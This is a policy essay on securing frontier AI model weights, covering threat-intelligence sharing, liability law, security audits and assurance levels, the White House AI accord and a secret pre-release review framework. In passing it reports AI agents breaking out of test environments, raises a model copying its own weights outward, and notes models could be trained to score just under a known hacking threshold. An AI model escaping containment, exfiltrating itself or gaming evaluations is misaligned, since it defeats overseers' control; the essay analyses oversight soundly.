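The most active new channel mainly deals with a different problem. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the Treasury and other agencies to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. It would co-ordinate the search for flaws in software, check the findings and help distribute fixes. (The order also created a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities.)

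The clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, was set up because AI models can quickly find flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. When several companies run such models on the same software, the models will often find the same flaws. Gold Eagle's tool identifies duplicate reports and helps check whether the flaws are real (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

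When an AI model finds a flaw in a popular database program, Gold Eagle can alert the program's maker and help get a fix to hospitals, banks and AI developers. A software fix won't help a frontier developer whose engineers are being bribed by a foreign intelligence service. The developer needs to know whom the service is approaching and what it is offering, and Gold Eagle was not set up to provide that information.

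Publishing details of a software flaw does little harm once most users have installed a fix. But agencies may need to keep intelligence about a spy's methods secret for years, because it can lose its value as soon as the spy learns that someone has it.

Gold Eagle can still help protect weights, since attackers may reach them through a flaw in ordinary software. But it does little about bribery, extortion or spies who apply for jobs, so a government should not present it as a general defense against weight theft.

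When Gold Eagle launched in July, the administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said the initiative included developers of open-source AI models but did not name them, Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* later described the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as its managers, but advised companies to consider their liability and the confidentiality of what they share before joining.

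### Legal protection for sharing

A company that reports a break-in may worry that customers will sue or that a regulator will use the report against it. Competitors that exchange information may fear being accused of collusion under antitrust law. Even watching a network for intruders can raise problems under wiretapping law.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The law also covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break surveillance rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

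However, the Act has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the Act does not protect anything new they do.

Most of those involved want a long renewal. By May, the White House was pressing for one, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

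The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and has blocked any long renewal that doesn't bar officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Until then, Congress will most likely pass another short extension. Government funding expires on the same day as the Act, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that the White House had suggested temporary funding until 31 March. If Congress extends the Act for the same period, companies will get less than four more months of protection.

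It is unclear how much harm the uncertainty has done. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) argues that repeated short extensions undermine the certainty that companies and government need. But Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. If so, it may affect frontier developers and a new AI-ISAC more than companies that have shared for years.

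The Act also predates generative AI. Daniel thought its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wanted Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation. For example, a developer might want to warn its rivals about 500 accounts that appear to be copying its model. These accounts may belong to paying customers who never broke into anything, so the company's lawyers may doubt that the Act applies. If every developer cut off the same customers after such a warning, it could look like a boycott. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, identified uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools.

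ANCHOR-CI's charter omits the old system's protection from liability for what participants said in meetings. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on that protection to speak candidly about their weaknesses. On 12 November the White House's AI task force discussed how to let infrastructure companies report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

### Too many agencies

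Mitch and colleagues also heard that the number of agency contacts confuses companies. A developer that suspects a job applicant of being a foreign spy could reasonably call the FBI, CISA or the NSA, and might get different advice from each. They recommend a single lead agency for AI developers. Some have suggested the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Mitch and colleagues think CISA or the NSA may be better at handling intelligence. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a dedicated AI threat fusion center.

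Staff changes make it harder to build relationships. In November 2026 Trump removed Cairncross, whose office was one of three due to set up the AI-ISAC. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was filling in until the Senate could consider a permanent replacement. CISA has been short of staff, and Daniel told Roll Call that it was sending out fewer alerts. The administration has since lifted limits on the agency's hiring and plans to add 200 essential staff, then at least 400 more.

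### Reluctance to admit breaches

When a company reports an attack, much of the immediate benefit goes to its competitors, because the company already knows about the attack. Competitors may also use the news to win the company's customers. Removing the company's name from the report protects it less than it would in most industries, because there are so few frontier developers that a rival could often guess which one was attacked.

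Mitch and colleagues suggest that companies may find it easier to confide in a small group of peers than in the government. This is plausible for technical details such as malicious addresses, but less so when a company would have to admit that someone has copied its model's weights, because its peers are also its rivals.

CNA reported that OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to disclose that their AI agents had broken out of test environments, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers found out. A company would have at least as much reason to keep a theft of model weights quiet.

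### Whether companies used earlier programmes

Earlier sharing programmes give some reason to doubt that companies will use new ones. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey of IT staff in North America and the United Kingdom whose organisations used threat intelligence. Only 17 percent named information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) or similar groups as their primary source, and 15 to 18 percent named a government programme. Others may have used these as secondary sources.

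They also cite a 2020 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, which found that the department had made limited progress on information sharing in 2017 and 2018. In their view, many federal platforms either got little use from companies or failed to improve the quality of threat information.

Some evidence favours the programmes. According to GAO, the intelligence community's inspector general reported in 2023 that agencies had met the requirements of the 2015 Act and shared threat information in a "timely and adequate manner". But a company may find a warning useless even when the agency sent it on time and within the law. Before anyone relies on a new channel, it would help to ask security teams whether a government warning has ever changed what they did.

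### Hiring former intelligence officers

Developers have also tried to acquire this knowledge by hiring former agency employees. In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic's recruits watch for threats among its own staff. Anthropic said in a filing to US regulators that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more such applications.

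OpenAI and Anthropic had already brought in senior figures from US security and intelligence agencies. Aristedes Mahairas became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025 after nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council, set up in 2025, includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

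A former intelligence officer knows how foreign services choose and approach their targets, which can help a company judge whether a series of odd job applications is a coincidence. They may also know which agency to call. But former officers must still keep classified information secret, and what they know about a particular service gradually goes out of date. They can help a company interpret a warning, but the company still needs a continuing supply of intelligence.

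Smaller companies may not be able to afford staff who have worked against a foreign intelligence service, although some of them also hold valuable weights. A hosting firm such as Fireworks may store models for many customers without employing anyone with that experience. Tearlines and public warnings probably matter more to these firms than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

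## Checking a developer's security claims from outside

Most outsiders cannot inspect a developer's systems to check whether its weights are secured to SL3, so they have to rely on some mix of the company's own statement, an audit of its documents, a test in which hired attackers try to steal the weights, and ongoing monitoring.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The company's own statement is the easiest evidence to get. It can show what the company claims, including which copies of the weights it means and as of what date, but not whether the claim is true. An admission of weakness is more credible than a claim of strength because the company has less to gain from it. Anthropic's admission in August that its security would not stop sophisticated state-backed hackers is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's mention of "multiple layers".

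A company's statement can also mislead by leaving things out. Anthropic publishes only a redacted version of its Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a fuller version for METR, a non-profit that studies risks from AI models. They relied solely on what Anthropic had written, and called their review relatively lightweight. Readers of the public version cannot tell whether the missing passages would change their conclusions, and a public summary of weight security would have the same weakness.

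In a document audit, outsiders compare a company's policies, settings and records with a list such as RAND's 262 controls for SL3. They can check things that are hard to test by attacking, such as whether the company vets its staff, but they usually have to rely on samples. If employees bypassed the two-person rule in 2 percent of recorded cases, an auditor who checks 50 random records has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one bypass (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Checking 150 raises that to 95 percent. Auditors cannot find an unrecorded copy of the weights by sampling records, and they cannot tell from the audit whether the controls together would stop a gang.

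*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack test can find problems a checklist misses, because hired attackers look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses.

A successful theft disproves the company's claim, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret, partly because hired testers obey the law. Of the 13 routes that RAND scored 4 or 5 for criminals and insiders, five involve bribery, extortion or tampering with suppliers. Testers can imitate these, for example by starting with an ordinary employee's login as if they had already bribed someone, but that doesn't show whether an employee would take a bribe. Testers also have less time. Three testers working for three weeks put in about two person-months, while a gang of ten working for six months puts in 60.

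A test's result also depends on luck. If a gang as skilled as the testers would succeed 40 percent of the time, the testers have a 60 percent chance of failing in a single test, but only about an 8 percent chance of failing in all of five independent tests (0.6⁵).

Audits and tests also go out of date, a weakness that continuous monitoring addresses. A developer might pass an audit on Monday and send a copy of its weights to a badly protected data centre on Friday. Monitoring software can report the new copy, or a change to the limit on outgoing data. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing major events as they happen, and automating checks on whatever changes fastest. They also want certificates to lapse or drop a level when the facts behind them change, though specialists have not agreed on how large a change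 should trigger this. Monitoring can show that the controls are still in place, but not that they were good enough to begin with. An intruder who takes over the monitoring can also make everything look normal.

### Two developers that claim SL3

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, both claim to meet SL3. Alder's auditors spent eight weeks comparing its records with RAND's 262 controls. They found 250 in place, and Alder fixed the other 12 before the auditors published their report. Birch hired six specialists to try to steal its weights over six weeks. They were allowed to trick staff, but not to bribe them or attack suppliers. They got into some internal email but never reached the weights.

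A government can infer that Alder has done the work on RAND's list, and can compare Alder with any other developer that auditors have checked against the same list. It can also infer that a gang as skilled as Birch's testers would probably struggle to reach Birch's weights by hacking or trickery. Which result is more useful depends partly on threat intelligence. If the government knows that a gang is bribing AI engineers, it will learn more from Alder's audit, which covered the programme against malicious insiders. Neither result is evidence of safety from a hostile state.

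An insurer needs a probability. Suppose it believes that half of the developers claiming SL3 are really at that level. Suppose also that 90 percent of genuine SL3 developers would withstand Birch's test, as would 50 percent of the others. For Alder's audit, the figures are 95 and 60 percent, because a company can install everything on a list and still be insecure. The chance that each developer is really at SL3 is then:

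Birch, after the attack test = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 64 percent

Alder, after the document audit = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 61 percent

A developer that passed both checks would reach about 74 percent if the two tend to miss different weaknesses. On these invented figures, either check alone justifies only a small discount. The insurer should also require both companies to report any new copies of the weights, since neither check covers what happens after it is done.

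A citizen may see only the words "independently verified at SL3". For Alder, they mean that someone outside the company checked its precautions, while for Birch they mean that skilled people tried to steal the weights and failed. Birch's meaning is easier to grasp but may be too reassuring. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud but auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues also expect developers to have a chance to fix problems before publication, as Alder did. Published results will tend to look good as a result, so a citizen can't conclude much from never having seen a bad one.

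### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a way to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. This includes claims about protecting model weights from theft. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have both experience of the field and a stake in the proposal.

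The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through the kind of connection customers use, plus a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
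| AAL-2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, security documents, records of decisions and past incidents, staff from several teams | Problems in systems they did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models, and any process or employee they ask about | Deception that involves collusion or corrupted monitoring, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
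| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Everything, with logs that reveal tampering and inspections without warning | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A security level such as SL3 describes how well a company protects its weights, while an assurance level such as AAL-3 describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusion. In an AAL-3 audit, auditors could conclude with high confidence that a company is only at SL1.

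AAL-1 is a weak basis for any claim about weight security because its auditors mostly study how a model behaves and rely on what the company tells them for much of the rest. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may protect its public service well but leave the systems that store its weights exposed. Auditors who examine only the service could miss the most serious weakness, even if their findings are accurate. At AAL-2, auditors should be able to detect basic failures of security controls, so a claim of SL3 probably needs at least an AAL-2 audit.

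The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it said AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and the two highest levels possibly during 2027 if investment began soon. METR has since carried out an assessment at Anthropic that resembles AAL-2 in length and access. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. The assessment covered how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI contributed to that, not how well the company protects their weights.

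### What the White House accord covers

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page agreement has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already doing some of what it calls for.

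The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check the same thing
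- appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

On 3 December the White House announced dates for these steps, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

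None of these commitments covers theft of weights. The accord mentions cybersecurity only as an area in which a model might be dangerous, alongside biological and chemical threats. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord while protecting its weights only to SL1. The commitments do overlap somewhat with weight security, because a model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would be entering systems in unintended ways, and a limit on outgoing data would hinder both the model and a human thief. The signatories also agreed to develop standards together, which could include weight security.

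OpenAI's early steps follow the accord's emphasis on behaviour. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and presented this as fulfilling its commitments. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

The accord also lets each company decide how deep its audit should go. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. One signatory could hire an auditor for three weeks and another for a year, and both would meet the December deadline.

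Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Their absence from it will matter more if the signatories extend it to weight security, because both companies' cloud services hold other developers' models.

### Auditors as targets for spies

A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit an auditor than an engineer. An auditor who works for several developers could also hold notes on the weak points of all of them.

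Auditors rarely need the power to copy weights, though. In the earlier bribery example, a gang had a 45 percent chance of finding at least one bribable person among the 60 who could approve a copy. Adding six auditors with the same authority would raise that to 48 percent, but it would stay at 45 percent if the auditors could only read settings and records.

Auditors' notes could leak, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors work on the company's premises or on devices that it issues and monitors, with legal liability for leaks. They also suggest a "clean room", a closed environment used in company mergers where a few people can study confidential information. Anthropic has adopted some of these measures. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, it gave six METR employees company hardware and office space but withheld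 customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Withholding the architecture is sensible, since a thief needs it to run stolen weights.

Giving each auditor access to only part of the company limits what any one of them can leak. But if one auditor sees only the network and another sees only staff vetting, both could miss an attack that uses a bribed employee to get past a network control. A lead auditor therefore has to combine the findings. This makes the lead auditor the most attractive target, so they need vetting and protection at least as strict as the developer's own staff get.

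### Auditors whom the company chooses

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and a company can decline to invite a strict reviewer back. NDTV reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

Anthropic has improved its terms for outside evaluators who want to publish. It could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it did neither. It now has three tiers of access for evaluators, and only those in the lowest tier still need its approval to publish. Anthropic can require those in the upper two to make redactions, but they may dispute these in public. METR is in the top tier.

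The results so far do not suggest that METR is lenient. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report, however, that redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

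Apollo's terms at OpenAI bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The restriction would matter a great deal in a security audit. Suppose an employee mentioned that nobody reads the requests to copy weights before approving them. If OpenAI did not confirm this, Apollo would need other evidence, or would have to report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

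Money is another source of pressure. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though companies give it access to models. For auditors who do charge, Brundage and colleagues want fees that do not depend on the findings, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and they propose a body to oversee auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

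Other fields often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. This safeguard is hard to apply to such a small industry. An auditor needs at least seven clients to keep each at or below 15 percent, and the accord has six signatories. The auditor could take on other kinds of work, or someone other than the developers could pay for the audits. Brundage and colleagues call for progress on alternative ways of paying by the end of 2026. Having an insurer or regulator choose the auditor as well as pay it would address the problem more directly.

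### Too few people with the skills

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that in large security audits he had seen two auditors report real problems in the areas they had time to reach, and he called the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

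A rough calculation supports him. If one person needs two working days to check each of RAND's 262 controls, the whole list takes 524 days. A team of six would need about 87 working days, or four months, for one developer. Auditing all six signatories in turn would take the team more than two years, and its first results would be badly out of date by then.

Brundage and colleagues accept that the pool is small and suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for separate parts of the work. Former employees of a developer could take narrow technical roles if they disclose any shares they hold. Automating routine checks would also help. The shortage is less severe in security than in other areas of AI because companies have long hired people to break into their systems.

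How much outside testing helps depends on the security level a developer claims. Testing SL3 mostly requires knowing how criminals work, and plenty of commercial testers know this. Far fewer people know how the strongest states carry out a top-priority operation, and many of them still work for a government.

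## What should be public, and who gets a say

Much of the best evidence about weight security reaches only a few people. Agencies remove sources from their warnings, evaluators accept limits on what they can publish, and Anthropic redacts its risk report. There are reasons for each, but together these choices leave most people unable to question decisions that could affect them.

A dispute in the United States has tested the arguments for and against secrecy in practice. In summer 2026 the Trump administration wrote a framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release, then declined to publish it. The framework is mainly about what models can do rather than who might steal them, but it still matters for weights because the government may hold a copy of a model, or control access to one, during the review.

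### The order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which also created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

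The other was a voluntary framework for working with developers. According to the White House text, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". It can also help choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

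The order called for the benchmarking, but not the framework, to be classified. Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline and previewed it on 4 August to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web reported that these three had already reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the preview that they had not yet seen the details.

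Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" has a clear definition. During the review, models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and the developer's own employees have limited access.

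The reasons given for keeping the framework secret have shifted. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that defenders of the decision cited national security and said the document was still evolving. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. In September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four agencies to obtain the framework and related records. A White House spokesperson replied that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

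By the end of October, the government had told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages that included the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Among other grounds, it cited the national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to classified material. Either officials classified some or all of the framework after August, or the earlier accounts were wrong.

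The claim that the document is still evolving is the weakest of these reasons. NIST's drafts are evolving too, and NIST publishes them so that people can suggest changes.

### Does detail help attackers?

People who favour secrecy argue that a detailed threat analysis can guide attackers. There is good evidence that attackers use published information about specific flaws. According to RAND, the SamSam ransomware attacks of 2015 to 2018 used flaws that had been public since 2010 to 2012, and had reportedly earned their creators $5.9 million by 2018. The Heartbleed bug shows the dangers of both secrecy and disclosure. Attackers had reportedly used it for months before its disclosure in 2014, while defenders knew nothing about it. Most of the damage it is known for came after disclosure, because many organisations were slow to install the fix.

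A simple calculation shows when publishing a flaw does more good than harm. Suppose a given attacker already knows about the flaw with probability *p*, and that a share *f* of defenders would fix it once they read about it. Before publication, nobody has fixed the flaw, so an attacker who knows about it gets in. After publication every attacker knows, but the flaw works only against defenders who have not fixed it:

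chance of a successful attack before publication = *p*

chance of a successful attack after publication = 1 − *f*

Publishing a security finding can protect a company from states while exposing it to amateurs. If a leading state has a 90 percent chance of already knowing the finding, publication helps against that state as long as more than 10 percent of defenders respond. Against an amateur with only a 5 percent chance of knowing it, publication helps only if more than 95 percent respond.

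Warning defenders privately works better than either, because the chance is then *p* × (1 − *f*). If a flaw affects only the leading developers, this may take half a dozen phone calls. But other firms also hold valuable weights, and a hosting company that nobody warns is no safer than before. The premise is sound for an unfixed flaw in a particular system, provided that somebody warns everyone who has the flaw.

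The case for secrecy is much weaker for general methods of attack, which RAND chose to publish. RAND expected most security experts to recognise most of its 38 attack vectors. It also found that even some senior specialists did not know about certain tools used by well-resourced states, or assumed they could not work. The attackers who matter most already know about these tools, so publication mainly helps defenders.

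RAND was more cautious about the defences of individual companies. It wrote that developers hold information "that they cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", and under its SL4 benchmark they should designate the details of their weight security systems as sensitive. RAND's table gives attackers' odds of success against a hypothetical average technology company, so it doesn't reveal where OpenAI, for example, keeps its weights. This limit on disclosure seems about right, although it means readers must take a few of the most advanced attack methods on trust.

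### Sources, tests and candour

Governments have reason to keep secret what they learn from spies and intercepted messages, because their sources need protection and an agency that exposes an informant may never recruit another. This does little to justify hiding rules that the government wrote itself, such as where a developer should send a model and who will look at it.

There is a stronger case for keeping the benchmark classified. Its threshold may reveal which hacking abilities the NSA most fears or already has, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. A commentary in Semafor objected that nobody approves medicines or checks car safety by secret methods, though it also said a government would want to keep an early look at models' hacking abilities private. The comparison with medicines supports publishing the procedure more strongly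 than publishing the tests, because a model, unlike a medicine, can be trained to get a particular result on known tests.

Developers cannot plan around a secret threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the order's threshold with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying AI systems are public. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that US rules previously relied on the amount of computing power used in training. Developers can calculate that themselves, but it is a crude guide to how well a model can hack. The order partly makes up for the secrecy by letting developers ask whether a model is covered.

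Companies may also speak more freely in private. Jenner & Block describes confidentiality protections as critical for developers who hand over models for review, partly because of public disclosure requests. This is the most plausible reason for withholding 28 of the 30 records, which are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners. According to Bot Mutiny, the government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists. A company that expected its customers' names to be published would probably stop sending them. The framework is different because it contains what the government told companies, rather than information they supplied.

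### The letter of September 2026

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy non-profit, and 27 other groups wrote to President Trump asking him to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. These groups disagree about how much the government should regulate AI, but all wanted it to disclose how it was doing so.

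The letter says there "may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" for confidentiality or national security, but that the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" must be disclosed. This leaves open whether the threshold for a covered model can be withheld, because the threshold is arguably a standard. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, made a clearer distinction when he told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

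A common argument for publishing is that outsiders can correct mistakes. Readers of RAND's 2024 study can see that it miscounts the vectors open only to states, because RAND printed the table. NIST can still fix its confusion of distillation with extraction, because it published the draft. If the framework does leave its two most important terms undefined, a public comment period would probably have brought complaints within days. Outsiders are much less able to correct a claim about what the strongest states can do, because few outsiders have any evidence. The argument is therefore stronger for publishing definitions and procedures than for publishing intelligence.

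The letter also argues that secrecy favours the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. Most of them will never build a model that the framework covers, so secrecy is a greater problem for a company approaching the frontier, which has to decide whether to take part in a process it cannot read about. The government could brief such companies privately, so this argument alone supports wider circulation rather than publication. But nobody knows exactly which companies will be frontier developers next year, and a document that hundreds of companies have read is unlikely to stay secret for long.

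### Holding the government to account

The accountability argument is harder to answer, because a private briefing for companies does nothing for the public. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced their removal from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

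The think tank concedes that a government may need to act against a dangerous model. It says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that outsiders cannot tell whether it was. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out because they can see neither the list of partners nor the rules for choosing them.

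The Center for American Progress is a liberal group with a low opinion of the Trump administration, which could bias its view. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of R Street, who favours light regulation, made a complaint similar to the one about licensing.

Congress and the courts can hold a government to account even when its documents stay secret. Members of Congress can read classified documents in closed sessions, and a judge can examine a withheld record in private. If both happened, the public would have some assurance that someone outside the administration had checked the rules, and secrecy would be easier to defend. But TechRadar described Congress as "in the dark" in September, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

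### Weights that anyone can download

The framework does not cover open-weight models, though officials told companies in August that they were considering adding them. Nolan reported one view that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles, and another that it could hurt them if customers came to prefer closed models with the government's approval. The exemption also leaves out the models that worry US officials most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary scheme might not have covered those anyway, because a Chinese company is unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model.

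RAND's scale is a poor fit for published weights. Every class of attacker can get them with certainty and at almost no cost, so the 38 attack vectors are irrelevant and there is no level of protection to aim for. RAND excluded such models for this reason, and added that whether to publish a model should depend on whether its risks justify controlling access.

In July 2026, more than 200 companies and other organisations signed a letter defending open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. Many of them build, host or sell chips for open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. They nevertheless concede that a developer cannot control weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

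They reply that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many researchers look for flaws, as open-source software does.

The comparison with software is only partly right. Openness helps people find problems in a model, but it helps them fix only those that harm the model's own users. When someone fixes a flaw in an open-source program, the people at risk are its users, who can protect themselves by installing the fix. The same is true of a flaw in an open-weight model that harms the people who run it, such as a tendency to leak a hospital's records. But if the danger is that the model can help someone attack a hospital, the attacker is the one running it and will keep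 the old version.

Critics of open weights can also argue that if a criminal gang's theft of a closed model would be a disaster, publishing an equally capable model cannot be harmless, since the gang gets it too. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes security hawks who find the spread of such capabilities intolerable for similar reasons, and others who find the likely restrictions almost as appalling. Defenders of openness can answer that a hospital the gang might attack also gets the published model. The strength of this answer depends on whether a particular ability helps defenders as much as attackers, and on whether similar models are already available.

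A threat analysis that included open models would have to cover different questions. Before release, a thief could take the still-secret weights while the developer is testing the model or deciding whether to publish it. After release, an attacker might alter a copy and pass it off as the original. RAND recognised this as an integrity issue but did not study it. The most important question is what people could do with the model.

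Review before release arguably makes more sense for open models than for closed ones. If officials find a serious danger a week after launch, the developer can switch off a closed model but can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Yet companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model for review, or what would happen if they did.

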